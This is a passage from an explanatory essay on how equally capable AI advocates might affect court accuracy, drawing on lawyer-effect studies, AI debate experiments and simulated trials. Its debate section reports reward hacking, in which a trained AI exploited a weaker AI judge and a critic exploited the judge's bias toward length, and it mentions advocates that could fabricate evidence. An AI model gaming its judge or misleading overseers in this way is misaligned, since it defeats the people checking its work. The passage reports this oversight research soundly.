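Cheaper advocates may also change how much evidence each side collects. In *Information gatekeepers* (2011), a laboratory study of opposed parties, participants gathered more when their own costs were low and when their opponent's were high. Equal AI would lower both sides' costs, so the first effect would increase evidence gathering and the second would reduce it.

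### How far do verdicts depend on the lawyer?

Better advocates can make courts more accurate only if lawyers affect the outcome. Murder cases in Philadelphia provide a test. Since April 1993, the public defender's office has represented every fifth murder defendant who can't afford a lawyer, and judges have appointed private lawyers for the other four. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make*, compared the two groups in cases from 1994 to 2005.

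The public defenders cut their clients' murder convictions by 19%, their chance of a life sentence by 62% and their expected time in prison by 24%. When Anderson and Heaton used the methods of older studies, which don't rely on random assignment, they found far smaller differences. Anderson had worked for the defenders' organization for eight years, but because cases were assigned by rotation, his sympathies could have had little effect on the result.

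Some of the gap comes from money and organization. The defenders worked in pairs, with investigators, and could hire experts from their own budget, while appointed lawyers had to ask a judge for the money. An AI advocate could read the file as well as a second lawyer, but it couldn't pay a pathologist.

Anderson and Heaton call the lawyer's effect "noise", because guilt shouldn't depend on who argues the case. We can't tell from the data which group's verdicts were closer to the truth, since a good defender can help both innocent and guilty clients avoid conviction. Giving every defendant the same AI advocate would remove much of this noise, but a defence that the AI overlooked would then go unheard in every case.

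### Two AI advocates and a weaker judge

AI safety researchers have run many experiments that resemble a trial with equal advocates. They want people to be able to check the work of AI systems that know more than they do. In a method called debate, two copies of the same AI argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI, picks one.

In Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the debaters had read a science-fiction story and the judges hadn't. The judges had to choose between two answers to a hard question about it. The table shows how often they were right:

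| Judge | Alone | After hearing one AI advocate | After hearing two opposed AI advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI | 48% | 54% | 76% |

An AI judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so hearing both sides closed much, but not all, of the accuracy gap between judges who couldn't read the story and one who could.

Khan and colleagues then made the advocates more persuasive, for instance by having each write up to 16 versions of an argument and use the one most likely to convince. Judges became more accurate when two advocates argued opposite sides, but less accurate when they heard only one, who was equally likely to be defending the right or the wrong answer. The single advocate is like a landlord's lawyer facing a tenant who has none, and better AI for the landlord alone would make errors more common. When people misjudged a debate, it was usually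 because the advocate for the right answer had argued badly, often by choosing weak quotations.

The judges could also check quotations, because a tool marked the ones that appeared in the story. Khan and colleagues warn that without it, the advocate for the wrong answer could invent a different story. In court, a tenant's photographs and bank records may likewise let the judge check the advocates' claims, provided the judge can tell that they are genuine.

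*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on nine kinds of task with AI judges. The judges were always more accurate with two advocates than with one. When the advocates had a text that the judge lacked, the judge was also more accurate with two advocates than with none, but it did better still when it could read the text itself. On mathematics, logic and other tasks where the judge could see everything, having two advocates improved accuracy little or not at all compared with having none. Balanced advocacy may therefore help more in a dispute over what happened in an apartment than in one over what a clause in the lease means.

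#### The newest results

The largest recent study with people is less encouraging than the 2024 figures. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people online and asked them about little-known scientific developments. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of the debate, and each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

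Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while hearing one advocate made no real difference (51% before and 49% after). The gain is substantial, but chance is 50%, so two equally capable advocates left people only modestly better than chance. The debates were short, and the judges were members of the public with no tool for checking quotations. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65%, which is some evidence for using juries and panels.

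AI judges gained less from debate. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. When Carro and colleagues put a false belief into Sonnet 4's instructions, it gave the right answer 13% of the time before the debate and 8% afterwards, though some other models improved. If a company supplied the AI arbitrator and wrote its instructions, even an excellent advocate for the customer might not be able to overcome a false premise in those instructions.

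Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps AI judges. One AI solved a programming or logic problem, a second AI of the same kind criticized the solution, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the judge tended to summarize the claims instead of checking them. Further rounds of argument changed almost no verdicts.

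A skilled advocate can also learn a judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained an AI on mathematics problems by rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. The judge was soon accepting more of its answers even though fewer were correct. When they trained the AI against a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. But at first the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won nearly every time, because the judge was biased towards length. A limit of 150 words or fewer fixed this, though it also cut some useful explanations short. Page limits in court can serve a similar purpose.

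#### Simulated trials

In *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) simulated trials of 200 real criminal cases, with AI systems playing the judge and the parties. The AI judge matched the real court's decision on whether to grant probation in 73% of cases after a full simulated trial, compared with 50.5% without one. Its prison terms fell in the right legal range about as often either way, 88% of the time with a trial and 87% without.

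Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, did the same for 100 civil cases and had another AI score how closely each judgment matched the real one. Arguing in stages raised the average score only slightly, from 5.11 to 5.19 with the main AI judge and by about a third of a point with two others. In a test of 30 cases, instructions that strengthened the plaintiff raised the score from 5.47 to 5.82, while strengthening the defendant lowered it to 4.91. Chen and colleagues suggest that a clear plaintiff makes it easier for the judge to see who is claiming what. They didn't strengthen both sides at once, which would have been the closest test of equal advocates.

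Both teams count a judgment as good when it matches the real court's decision. If real courts make a systematic mistake, a simulation that copies it scores well.

### Would a more active judge help?

In much of continental Europe, judges question witnesses and gather evidence themselves, a procedure called inquisitorial. In 2002 Francesco Parisi proposed treating such a system as one in which the judge's own findings carry more weight than the parties' evidence.

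Economists have modeled a lawsuit as a contest in which the side that spends more wins, but the side in the right gets a head start from the judge's inquiries. Suppose $10,000 is at stake. If the judge makes no inquiries, the two sides together spend $10,000 on average, and each wins half the time regardless of who is right. If her inquiries are worth $5,000 of legal work to the side in the right, the two sides together spend $5,000 on average, and the side in the right wins 62.5% of the time. When volunteers played this game in a laboratory, the side in the right won more often when the judge made inquiries, and both sides spent less, but they also settled less often.

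The game favours active judges because it assumes that being right is no advantage without the judge's help. Milgrom and Roberts assumed nearly the opposite, that the side in the right can always prove it. Real disputes fall between these two assumptions, and equally capable advocates would probably move them closer to Milgrom and Roberts's. An active judge would then be most useful when good advocates still can't get the facts, such as when one side holds all the records, or when neither side wants something known. For example, a landlord and a tenant may both prefer not to mention that the apartment was never legal to rent.

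Asking more questions may not help judges much. In the 2024 experiments with people, judges who could question the AI advocates after each round were no more accurate than those who only read the transcript. The AI judges that benefited from a critic benefited because they checked its claims. A housing judge could similarly open the city's inspection record herself or order a new inspection, which judges in New York City rarely did.

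An active judge could also reduce the effect of money. Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, calculate that a contest between the parties always achieves a given quality of justice at a lower social cost than an investigation by the judge. But each party can investigate only as much as it can afford, which may produce large inequalities, whereas the state controls the spending when the judge investigates. AI makes legal research cheap for both sides, so this argument now applies mainly to expenses such as engineers' reports. A judge who investigates needs more time for each case and may settle on a theory early, the kind of bias that Thibaut's two speakers reduced.

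### When the law favours one side

If equal advocates and careful judges eliminated every mistake, outcomes would match the law, but the law itself may favour landlords. Tennessee's does so by requiring tenants to give notice before they withhold rent over repairs. Other states are more generous to tenants.

Imagine 100 tenants in each of two states, all of whom stopped paying rent because their landlords neglected repairs. In the strict state only 10 of them have a valid defence, because the others gave no notice. In the generous state 90 do. The table shows how many tenants would win under three kinds of court:

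| | Judge hears only the landlord | Judge hears both but errs at random in 30% of cases | Every decision is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict state | 0 | 34 | 10 |
| Generous state | 0 | 66 | 90 |

In the strict state, tenants do better with a careless judge than with a perfect one, because most of her mistakes favour tenants the law doesn't protect. Real errors probably fall mainly on tenants who come to court alone or don't come at all, rather than at random, so the first column is closer to what happens now. Equal advocates should therefore help tenants in both states, but at most 10 tenants in the strict state and 90 in the generous one.

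Enforceable contract terms, including most arbitration clauses, can also limit tenants and customers. The better a judge understands such a clause, the more reliably she will enforce it. But in Massachusetts, where the law gives tenants strong claims over neglected repairs, accurate decisions would often cost landlords money.

Advocates can do more where the law is vague, because a judge may accept a new reading of it. In the strict state, a tenant's AI could argue that the notice rule shouldn't apply when the landlord obviously knew about the boiler. If the statute has no such exception, the landlord's AI will point that out, and a judge trying to apply the law accurately will have to agree.
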